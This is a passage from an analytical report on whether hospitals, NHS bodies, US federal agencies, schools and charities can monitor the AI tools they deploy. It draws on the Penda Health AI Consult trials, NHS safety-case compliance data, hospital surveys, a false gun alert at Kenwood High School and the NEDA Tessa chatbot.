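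The gap between the two periods could also be due to chance. Their confidence intervals overlap, although that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the periods as independent, suggests that if the tool's true effect was the same in both, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time for treatment errors, 18% for diagnostic errors and 4% for history-taking. Only the history-taking gap passes the usual 5% threshold.

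Errors in ordering tests, by contrast, fell by slightly less in the main period. This may be noise, or the tool's alerts about tests may not have been very informative. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment and 34% of those left in green. For tests, they found errors in 29% and 31%, so persuading clinicians to heed those alerts might not have helped much.

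OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Those physicians agreed with one another only moderately more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI also has an interest in how people explain the result. It writes in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", which would leave deployers responsible for most of the remaining problems.

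The fall in the left-in-red rate is harder to explain away than the change in error rates. A change in the patients or the season would have affected both groups, but the rate fell only among clinicians with the tool. Something Penda did between February and April made them act on more warnings. It is unclear how much of that was due to coaching and how much to faster software.

### What happened to the patients

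Four days after the first study ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a larger test of whether the tool improved their health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They had randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

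The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favors the tool, so the result is compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

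The raw percentages and the adjusted ratio point in opposite directions, which can happen when the two groups of patients are distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, comparing the raw percentages can mislead.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An independent panel still judged that clinicians with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their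 own. In the formula for expected harm, s is small for most of these patients, so even a large fall in clinical errors may prevent little measurable harm.

The trial also showed how often clinicians acted on warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool, because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. Patients might have benefited more if clinicians had followed more of the good advice, but the trial can't show this because it compared clinicians with and without the tool, rather than clinics with more and less management.

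The trial had fewer than 200 treatment failures across 16 clinics, too few to measure well how much the tool's effect differed between them. Taken alone, the estimates suggest that the organization hardly matters, because they favored the tool at 14 of the clinics and varied little. The researchers measured the variation with τ (tau), the standard deviation of the tool's effect across clinics on a logarithmic scale, and estimated it at 0.22. With their average odds ratio of 0.76, this implies that the true odds ratio at most clinics would lie between about 0.5 and 1.2. But τ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.67, and at 0.67 the range would run from about 0.2, a very large benefit, to 2.8, a serious harm.

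Even a precise finding of low variation between the clinics would be weak evidence about deployer capacity in general, because all 16 belong to one company and share the same records system, audits and performance feedback. In the same way, if the first housing charity had 16 branches, each with a caseworker who read the transcripts, the branches would get similar results however much the caseworkers mattered.

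### When following the advice is the mistake

Getting staff to act on more alerts helps only if the alerts are right. In the trial, the panel judged 4.2% of the red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician who followed every alert would have followed those too.

Results from an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open by clicking a button, are more concerning. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians used the tool. It gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and some or all of that advice appeared in the clinician's final notes in 67 of them (58%). When the tool's advice could have reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes, the clinician used it to do so in only 22% of cases. Follow-up reviews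 found that no patient came to harm from the bad advice.

The contrast between 58% and 22% may exaggerate how readily clinicians followed bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the tool had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down. Such advice ends up in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, while following good advice usually requires a change. Still, a tool that approves a mistake may stop the clinician from reconsidering it.

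The left-in-red rate can't show this problem, because it measures whether the clinician ended up agreeing with the model. A manager who rewards a low rate also rewards clinicians who accept wrong alerts. Penda reduced this danger by reviewing the alerts before it pushed clinicians to follow them.

Use of the earlier version also depended on more than the software. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians said that training and support from colleagues had helped them overcome their early doubts, though slow internet connections still got in the way. By September 2024, use ranged from about 41% of visits at one of the company's clinics to 81% at another.

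Penda also has much better infrastructure than most Kenyan clinics, according to Obong'o and colleagues, who advise other organizations to assess their own equipment and capacity for change before adopting such a tool. A clinic without Penda's data team could not have calculated a left-in-red rate or coached anyone to improve it.

### One product in several organizations

Studies of a single product at independent hospitals come closer to comparing organizations, but their results are hard to interpret. England's National Health Service introduced AI software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. According to *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (2025), 54 hospitals were using it by the end of the program. Half took more than 4.7 months to start after receiving funding, and some were much faster than others. The researchers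 also compared patients' outcomes by how much experience each hospital had with the software. That comparison can show whether hospitals get better with practice, but not whether hospitals that assign more people to oversee the software do better.

Hospitals also treat different patients. Epic, a medical records software company, sells a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, published by the University of Michigan in 2023, reported that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An excellent cancer hospital could therefore get worse results from the model than a mediocre hospital with healthier patients.

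Epic has since replaced that model. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the current version can be adapted to each hospital and that researchers had validated it in four health systems in 2026. How a hospital sets up such a model still matters. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that a sepsis model gave some advance warning but raised many false alarms, which could limit its usefulness unless hospitals chose the alert threshold carefully and tailored its use. A lower threshold catches more cases but gives nurses more false alarms to check, so the best setting depends partly on how many nurses the hospital has.

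Researchers often try to remove the effects of staffing, along with other differences between sites, through statistical adjustment. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) examined the use in several English hospital departments of AI that outlines the organs radiotherapy should avoid. The departments differed in staffing, workflow and types of patients, and two didn't use AI during the study. Adjusting for the department can make the estimate of the AI's effect fairer, but it doesn't show which of those differences mattered.

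Interviews give a better idea of what organizations do differently, though they can't measure its effect. In *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults* (2026), staff at Chinese primary care institutions described what happened to AI alerts about patients with chronic diseases. Staff could change the follow-up plan when the alerts went to a team that managed those patients, but the alerts were less likely to affect care when nobody was assigned to deal with them. One doctor said that "someone must be responsible for checking it", or an alert might just stay in the system.

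Randomized trials in other areas of medicine suggest that clinicians' response to the AI is a common weak point. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 54 trials and found that about three-quarters favored AI. Fourteen tested tools that predict problems or support decisions, and four of these had neutral or mixed results. In those four, the AI often interrupted clinicians with alerts that required a response. One such system found many more possible missed diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of its alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

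A better design can reduce how much an organization has to do. At Penda, clinicians first had to remember to press a button for advice from AI Consult, and the tool reviewed about 60% of visits. When Penda made the checks automatic, it reviewed every visit by a clinician who had the tool. But in the first month, those clinicians ended nearly as many visits with a red alert unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts.

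## How much capacity public bodies and nonprofits have

Penda could coach its clinicians because it had people to count the unresolved warnings and managers with time to act on the numbers. The second housing charity has neither, and evidence from England's National Health Service (NHS), American hospitals and US federal agencies suggests that much larger organizations often can't show they have such people either. Most of this evidence covers whether an organization made or documented certain checks, which only roughly indicates how quickly it would stop a system that went wrong.

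### Why one product needs many safety cases

Since 2012, English law has required two safety cases for a digital tool used in health or adult social care. The maker writes one under the standard DCB0129, and the organization that deploys the tool writes the other under DCB0160. An NHS organization must not buy a tool without the maker's safety case or put it into use without its own.

Every customer can reuse the maker's safety case, but each has to write its own deployer's safety case, even if a neighboring hospital has already written one for the same product. Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors at the first hospital read each draft before the patient leaves, while doctors at the second approve the day's drafts in the evening, after patients have collected their medicines. If the scribe writes 50 milligrams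 instead of 15, the first hospital has a good chance of correcting the dose before the patient takes it. The maker can measure how often its software mishears a dose, but it doesn't know when each hospital's doctors read the drafts.

The deployer must assess how badly the tool could harm patients in the deployer's own setting and what would limit that harm. It must do this when it introduces the tool, while staff use it, when the maker updates it and when the deployer retires it. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessment. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study plan for AI in ambulance services, contrasts safety cases with an approach that assumes a technology is safe if it meets a list of technical standards.

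On paper, this is closer to an assessment of deployer capacity than most of the duties the EU places on deployers. But the deployer assesses itself, and no central body checks whether it has done so.

### What NHS organizations could show

Nobody collected the figures, so for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025. Public bodies are legally required to answer such requests, and 204 of the organizations replied. The 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments in total. A tool used by ten organizations counts as ten deployments because each organization needs its own safety case.

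Where organizations gave enough information, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases from both the maker and the deployer, 8.7% had only the maker's, 4.6% had only the deployer's, and 70.1% had neither. (These percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some organizations didn't answer every question.) Deployers had therefore documented their own assessments for only about 22% of tools. Thirteen organizations reported both safety cases for every tool, and the largest of these had 50 tools.

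Organizations had usually written their own safety case for a tool when they had the maker's (about two-thirds of such tools), but rarely when they didn't (about 6%). Many seem to fail at getting the maker's safety case, even though asking a supplier for a document takes much less work than assessing a tool. One organization said it doesn't ask for the maker's safety case when it buys software because "suppliers should provide this by default", and that it doesn't record whether they do. Other organizations may have done the work but can't find the documents.

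Twenty-five of the organizations that replied gave no figures, in some cases because they had no central register of clinical systems. Without a register, an organization would struggle to tell which of its services depend on an AI model that the provider has just withdrawn.

Organizations also differed in what they counted. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, reported anywhere from 3 tools to 1,115, and one organization counted only its "five core" patient-record systems. A trust with a thorough list may therefore look worse than one that lists only the systems it has assessed. This may partly explain why the average organization had both safety cases for 34.7% of its tools, twice the rate for all tools taken together. The two figures can differ this much only if organizations with many tools had assessed a smaller share of them.

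The study covered all kinds of digital tools, including clerical software, so it doesn't show how many AI tools lacked a safety case. AI tools might do better than average because they are newer, and one organization said it started clinical safety work only in 2022 and only for new systems and upgrades. They might also do worse, because clinicians can start using them without telling anyone. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, reports that NHS England has told organizations to stop using unregistered AI scribes. Two of the study's researchers, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that a letter from NHS England about such scribes revealed that many clinicians didn't know their legal obligations.

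### Missing paperwork and actual harm

A missing safety case doesn't mean a tool has hurt anyone. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that older systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults in health software can stay hidden for years. One program that estimated the risk of heart disease had errors from 2009 to 2016, which affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women.

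These examples show that an absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety, especially where staff blame software problems on something else or have no time to report them. They don't show that a safety case would have revealed the faults. Some safety cases are barely edited templates or copies of another organization's document, and the study didn't assess the quality of those it counted. The 17.3% may therefore include tools that nobody has examined carefully, and the 70.1% may include tools that a competent team monitors every day without having written a safety case.

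Oskrochi and Grimes also sell clinical safety services, so they stand to gain if the NHS does more of this work. But the numbers came from the NHS organizations, and people in the field seem to find them believable. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the safety officers' council, called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

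### Who has time to do the work

*Unfit for the future?*, a second analysis by the same research team, published in August 2026, used the organizations' written comments and figures on their clinical safety officers. BMJ Group summarizes the results. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average, and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services, had 0.4. The comments suggested that both figures were too high, because most officers did the job alongside other duties. Eleven organizations had made the job part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. Such a leader has the authority to stop a tool but is unlikely to have time to look for problems with it.

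The average trust in the first study had 107 tools, or about 82 for each full-time officer. With about 220 working days a year, an officer would have less than three days per tool to cover the first assessment, every update and any incidents. That may be more than enough for old software that rarely changes, but an AI tool whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months would need more time.

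The researchers identified four causes of poor compliance:

- Organizations misunderstood the standards. Some refused to answer the original request on the grounds that it might interfere with preventing or detecting crime, which has little to do with clinical safety.
- They lacked basic arrangements for oversight, such as a register of tools.
- Their process for assessing tools didn't work well.
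- They treated the safety officer's job as an extra task for someone who already had another one.

Each problem makes the others worse. An officer with half a day a week can't build a register, for instance, and without a register managers can't see that half a day is too little. But the researchers inferred these causes from short written comments and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the list doesn't show which cause matters most or which would be cheapest to fix.

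Training is another weakness. Oskrochi and colleagues write that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it in online modules they complete alone. In their experience, a good officer understands the technology, has enough clinical experience to see how it will affect patients' care, and is confident enough to challenge senior managers during a purchase. A short course can do little to build that clinical experience or confidence.

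NHS England is reviewing both standards. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* attributes the review to faster digital change and a move away from building software in one long sequence of stages. New standards could suit frequently updated AI better, but trusts would still need people to apply them.

### How many American hospitals check their models

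American hospitals report doing considerably more, though they were asked different questions. The American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology has included questions about predictive AI since 2023. These models estimate, for example, which patients will develop sepsis or miss an appointment. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Of those, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use.

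Those figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, 57% had checked all or most for bias, and 58% had monitored all or most after launch. A hospital that closely monitors its sepsis model but not its appointment-scheduling model could count toward the 79% but not the 58%.

Hospitals that don't evaluate their scheduling models can overlook harm to patients. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments and double-booked their slots. It used information such as ethnicity, body mass index and how patients paid. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. The university's clinicians decided that the tool might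 harm patients, and the health system offered flexible appointments and help with transportation instead. An accuracy test alone might not have revealed the problem, because even if the model predicted absences correctly, the patients it flagged could still get worse care.

Few hospitals said they did no monitoring, but 18% said they didn't know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Monitoring may happen in a clinical department that this person never hears from. Even so, in an emergency, a nurse who noticed strange risk scores might have trouble finding out whom to tell.

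*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in the same surveys. The share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The rise is so sharp that it may partly reflect one or two hospital chains answering "don't know" throughout.

### Two results from one survey

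Published figures on how many hospitals evaluated their predictive AI in 2023 appear to conflict. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated its accuracy and 73% evaluated it for bias. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used the same survey but reported 61% and 44%, respectively, in the journal *Health Affairs*.

The two teams' figures probably differ because they counted different survey answers. The survey asked whether a hospital had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of its models. Chang and colleagues got their higher figures by counting every answer except "none" and "don't know". If only "all" and "most" count, their figures for 2023 fall to 63% and 44%, almost the same as Nong's. Huang and colleagues, who also counted only "all" and "most", got 62.6% and 45%. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), Nong's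 team describes its results as showing how many hospitals "systematically evaluated" their models, which fits the stricter count. The small remaining differences could come from how each team handled missing answers and weighted the sample.

The stricter count is more useful for measuring deployer capacity. A hospital that has checked one of its ten models has shown that it knows how to check them, but the other nine can still fail unnoticed.

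### Which hospitals check most

Chang and colleagues also compared types of hospital. The table shows what share of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Tested accuracy | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| 100–399 beds | 75% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 48% |
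| Nonprofit | 72% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 52% | 49% |

A hospital's size makes a modest difference, and for accuracy testing it makes none above 100 beds. Belonging to a multi-hospital system makes a much larger difference. Most independent hospitals didn't use predictive AI, and of those that did, only 38% monitored all or most of their models.

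For-profit hospitals reported the most checking, and hospitals owned by state, county or city governments reported the least. The for-profit result comes from 222 hospitals, many of which probably belong to a few large chains. If a chain's headquarters tests models and answers the survey the same way for all its hospitals, one decision can change the percentage a lot.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often. This corrects for the shortage of small hospitals among the respondents, but not for the possibility that a small hospital with a good monitoring program is more willing to respond than one without.

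### Adoption is moving faster than checking

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) tested whether hospitals wait to use new AI until they can check it. It compared hospitals' use of generative AI, such as AI scribes, with how thoroughly they checked their older predictive models. Hospitals got credit for each of three practices they applied to most or all of their predictive models: testing accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% got credit for all three and 33% for none.

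The most careful hospitals adopted generative AI later than some less careful ones. Among hospitals that used it in 2024 or planned to within a year, those with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to have started than those with only one, after adjustment for other differences. Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals were waiting for better evidence. Hospitals with none of the practices also started later than those with one, so early adoption was not simply a sign of carelessness.

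Whether a hospital had generative AI in its records system seemed to depend heavily on the vendor. In 2024, 49% of hospitals using Epic's system had it, compared with 16% of those using Oracle's. When a vendor adds an AI feature to software a hospital already owns, the hospital can switch it on without hiring anyone who could evaluate it.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025. The paper describes this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 survey counted only AI built into the hospital's records system. On that narrower definition, use still nearly doubled, from 32% to 61%.

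Critical access hospitals, which are very small, mostly remote hospitals with no more than about 25 beds, are among the hospitals with the weakest monitoring of AI. In 2024, only 47% of those with predictive AI had monitored all or most of their models. In 2025, they were less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI but, after adjustment, about as likely to use generative AI, which is harder to check. A hospital can compare a sepsis model's predictions with the patients who later developed sepsis, but to find a mistake in an AI scribe's notes, someone has to remember what the patient said or listen to a recording.

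### What federal agencies had done by the deadline

US federal agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place or stop using any system that didn't meet them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with agencies' published lists of AI uses (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, had the most work to do among the agencies for which FedScoop gave numbers. It filled in nine sections on risk management for each of its 90 high-impact uses, which include helping review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool for removing personal information from documents.

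Other agencies' claims were less convincing. A NASA spokesperson said that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's own list, the agency was still developing a way to monitor the system and hadn't finished an independent review. The State Department's list didn't include how people could appeal decisions involving its two remaining high-impact systems. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update and didn't answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security uses an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by matching their faces or other physical features against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that the department had known about the deadline and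 that the shutdown was no excuse.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely determines anyone's benefits. But reclassification exempts a system from the required practices without improving the agency's ability to monitor it, so a higher compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean that agencies have more capacity.

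Completed forms have the same weakness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has told lawmakers that the Department of Veterans Affairs has longstanding problems managing its technology projects. GAO added the department's health care to its list of high-risk government programs in 2015 because of system-wide problems. The department may monitor its AI better than its other technology, but the nine completed sections don't show that.

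### What auditors found

Auditors can ask for records instead of relying on an agency's description of itself. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, reported that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and hadn't yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It also kept inconsistent records of how it checked the quality of the data behind high-impact models (Bracken 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). As with the NHS, the agency may have done some of the checks without recording them. But if a model began flagging the wrong taxpayers, staff without those records would need longer to find out whether bad data was the cause.

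Several federal audits point to a shortage of people who understand AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies had reportedly more than doubled their AI use from 2023 to 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, officials told the auditors that they had limited access to data scientists and other experts who could judge a vendor's proposal or assess a system's performance. Agencies also weren't systematically collecting or sharing lessons from earlier purchases, so one agency could repeat another's mistake.

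Even the Department of Defense has this problem. It reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026 and has adopted a strategy that prioritizes speed. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the department's AI office address its need for staff to work on responsible use. It also recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials discuss and resolve such issues, and how often the forum meets. The department hadn't settled these basic questions about escalation four years after its AI office began this work.

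The Small Business Administration published its first list of AI uses in March 2026, although the requirements went back to 2020. Its officials told GAO they couldn't explain why there were no earlier lists because of poor documentation and turnover among the staff responsible. The agency says it has no high-impact AI, so the delay may have done little harm.

### What capacity seems to depend on

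Money helps organizations test AI. In the 2023 hospital survey, hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test models on their own patients. Nong's team suggested reasons why others didn't, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody required it. A grant could fix the cost and skill problems but wouldn't change that belief. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports on a 2025 survey of health-system finance chiefs. In that survey, 70% said they had some process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier, but only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The Defense Department's staffing problem shows that even an enormous budget isn't sufficient.

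Size has mixed effects because a larger organization has more staff but also more systems to watch. NHS organizations with more tools had assessed a smaller share of them. Among federal agencies, Veterans Affairs completed its forms for 90 systems, while Homeland Security published nothing. A very small agency can have an easier task. One that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., told FedScoop that it was short of money and staff, but that most of the data it used was not highly sensitive.

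In-house expertise also appears to matter. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that hospitals that developed their own models evaluated them more often than hospitals that bought theirs. This is partly because building a predictive model requires testing it. The finding doesn't prove that the same data scientists would test a vendor's product, though they would know how.

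The widest gap in the American data is between independent hospitals and those in a larger system. A system can employ one team to test a model for 20 hospitals, none of which could afford the team alone. Hospitals in systems also tend to be larger and to use the leading records vendor, and the table doesn't separate these effects. Nong's analysis for 2023 also found more testing in multi-hospital systems.

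The survey's wording may exaggerate the advantage. The question was whether anyone had evaluated a model using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small rural hospital could truthfully answer yes because its system's headquarters had tested the model on patients at a large city hospital. Since Epic's older sepsis model did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, that test might not have shown how the model would perform at the rural hospital. The English standards address this problem by requiring each organization to assess its own setting, but that means a great deal of duplicated work, which most organizations don't do.

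Small charities are harder to judge from these figures. About two-thirds of American hospitals are nonprofits, and 56% of them monitor all or most of their predictive models, so nonprofit status itself does not prevent monitoring. But a hospital has an information technology department, while a housing charity may have only one caseworker and a volunteer. The English research left out general practices and adult social care, where many small organizations work, so it does not show how well they comply.

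If the benefit comes from belonging to a larger group, outside organizations could supply some of it. Nong suggests that regional centers could help with evaluating AI, like those the US government set up to help medical practices and hospitals adopt electronic records. The English researchers propose assessing each product centrally and managing its risks locally. For a housing charity, a shared center could test the chatbot on real questions about evictions and list the mistakes to look for, but the charity would still have to monitor its own chatbot and respond to problems.

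## What incidents in schools, charities and government show

Unlike counts of safety cases and completed forms, a well-investigated incident can show how an organization behaves when an AI system goes wrong, including who noticed the mistake, whom they told, and what happened next.

### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to look for guns in security camera images. The software sends possible sightings to principals and safety assistants at the school, and to safety staff at the school system's central office. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), only the central safety staff decide what to do. They look at the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Everyone else receives alerts and cancellations for information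 only.

The school system published this timeline for the evening of October 20, 2025:

- **7:04 p.m.** The software sends an alert about a student at Kenwood High School.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** The executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
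- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The student, Taki Allen, had been holding a bag of chips. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). His grandfather told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

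Trained people monitoring the alerts recognized the mistake within about two minutes, but escalation failed because the news didn't reach the principal, who could still act on the false alert. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

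The police department had the information too. Its facilitator had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it, and ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the department. The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, which left enough time to stop the response by phone if anyone had connected the two reports.

Sending an alert to more people can make it more likely that someone escalates a false one. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them calls is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. The formula for expected harm leaves this out because it treats escalation only as a way to prevent harm, whereas at Kenwood the principal's escalation of a false alert caused the harm.

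School officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the software went live, but the investigators couldn't verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. The investigators recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, train its executives and the police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system agreed to adopt them. The app would help most if opening an old alert immediately showed that it had been canceled, because then the principal wouldn't have to remember any training.

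A better model might not have flagged the student. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The rest weren't necessarily all mistakes, since an alert might correctly show something that needed no police response. But a detector that rarely misses a gun will probably raise many false alarms, and the human reviewers are there to catch them. Even if the model raised a tenth as many alerts, there would still be hundreds, and each cancellation would have to reach everyone who had seen the alert.

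Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, explaining that the software looks at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. That explanation is incomplete, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if its training images contained few dark-skinned hands. To find out, someone would have to compare its false alarm rates for different groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which no one could learn by testing the software.

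### A chatbot upgrade at an eating disorders charity

The staff at Kenwood knew what their software was supposed to do, but the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, said in 2023 that it hadn't known its chatbot could write new answers.

Researchers led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft had built the chatbot, called Tessa, with money from NEDA. It took users through a several-week course on body image and could use only replies that people had written in advance. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* describes a small study in which college students who used Tessa became less concerned about their weight and shape than a control group. The difference remained after six months.

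Another study by the same team found that Tessa could miss warning signs. When it asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user replied "Don't eat," and the next message congratulated the user on the hard work. The researchers fixed some of these problems. Prewritten replies stop a chatbot from inventing advice, but they may not suit what the user just wrote.

NEDA also had a helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in the previous year. Five or six paid staff ran it with two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many came from people in crisis, whom the volunteers weren't trained to help. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply to a message.

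On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that it would lay them off in June. Four days earlier, the staff had notified NEDA of their vote to form a union, but NEDA denied that the layoffs were connected to it. NEDA told volunteers that it would switch to "AI-assisted technology" and named the chatbot Tessa as the resource. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest that a chatbot could replace human connection.

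By then Tessa was no longer the chatbot the researchers had tested. A company called Cass operated it for NEDA free of charge. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them.

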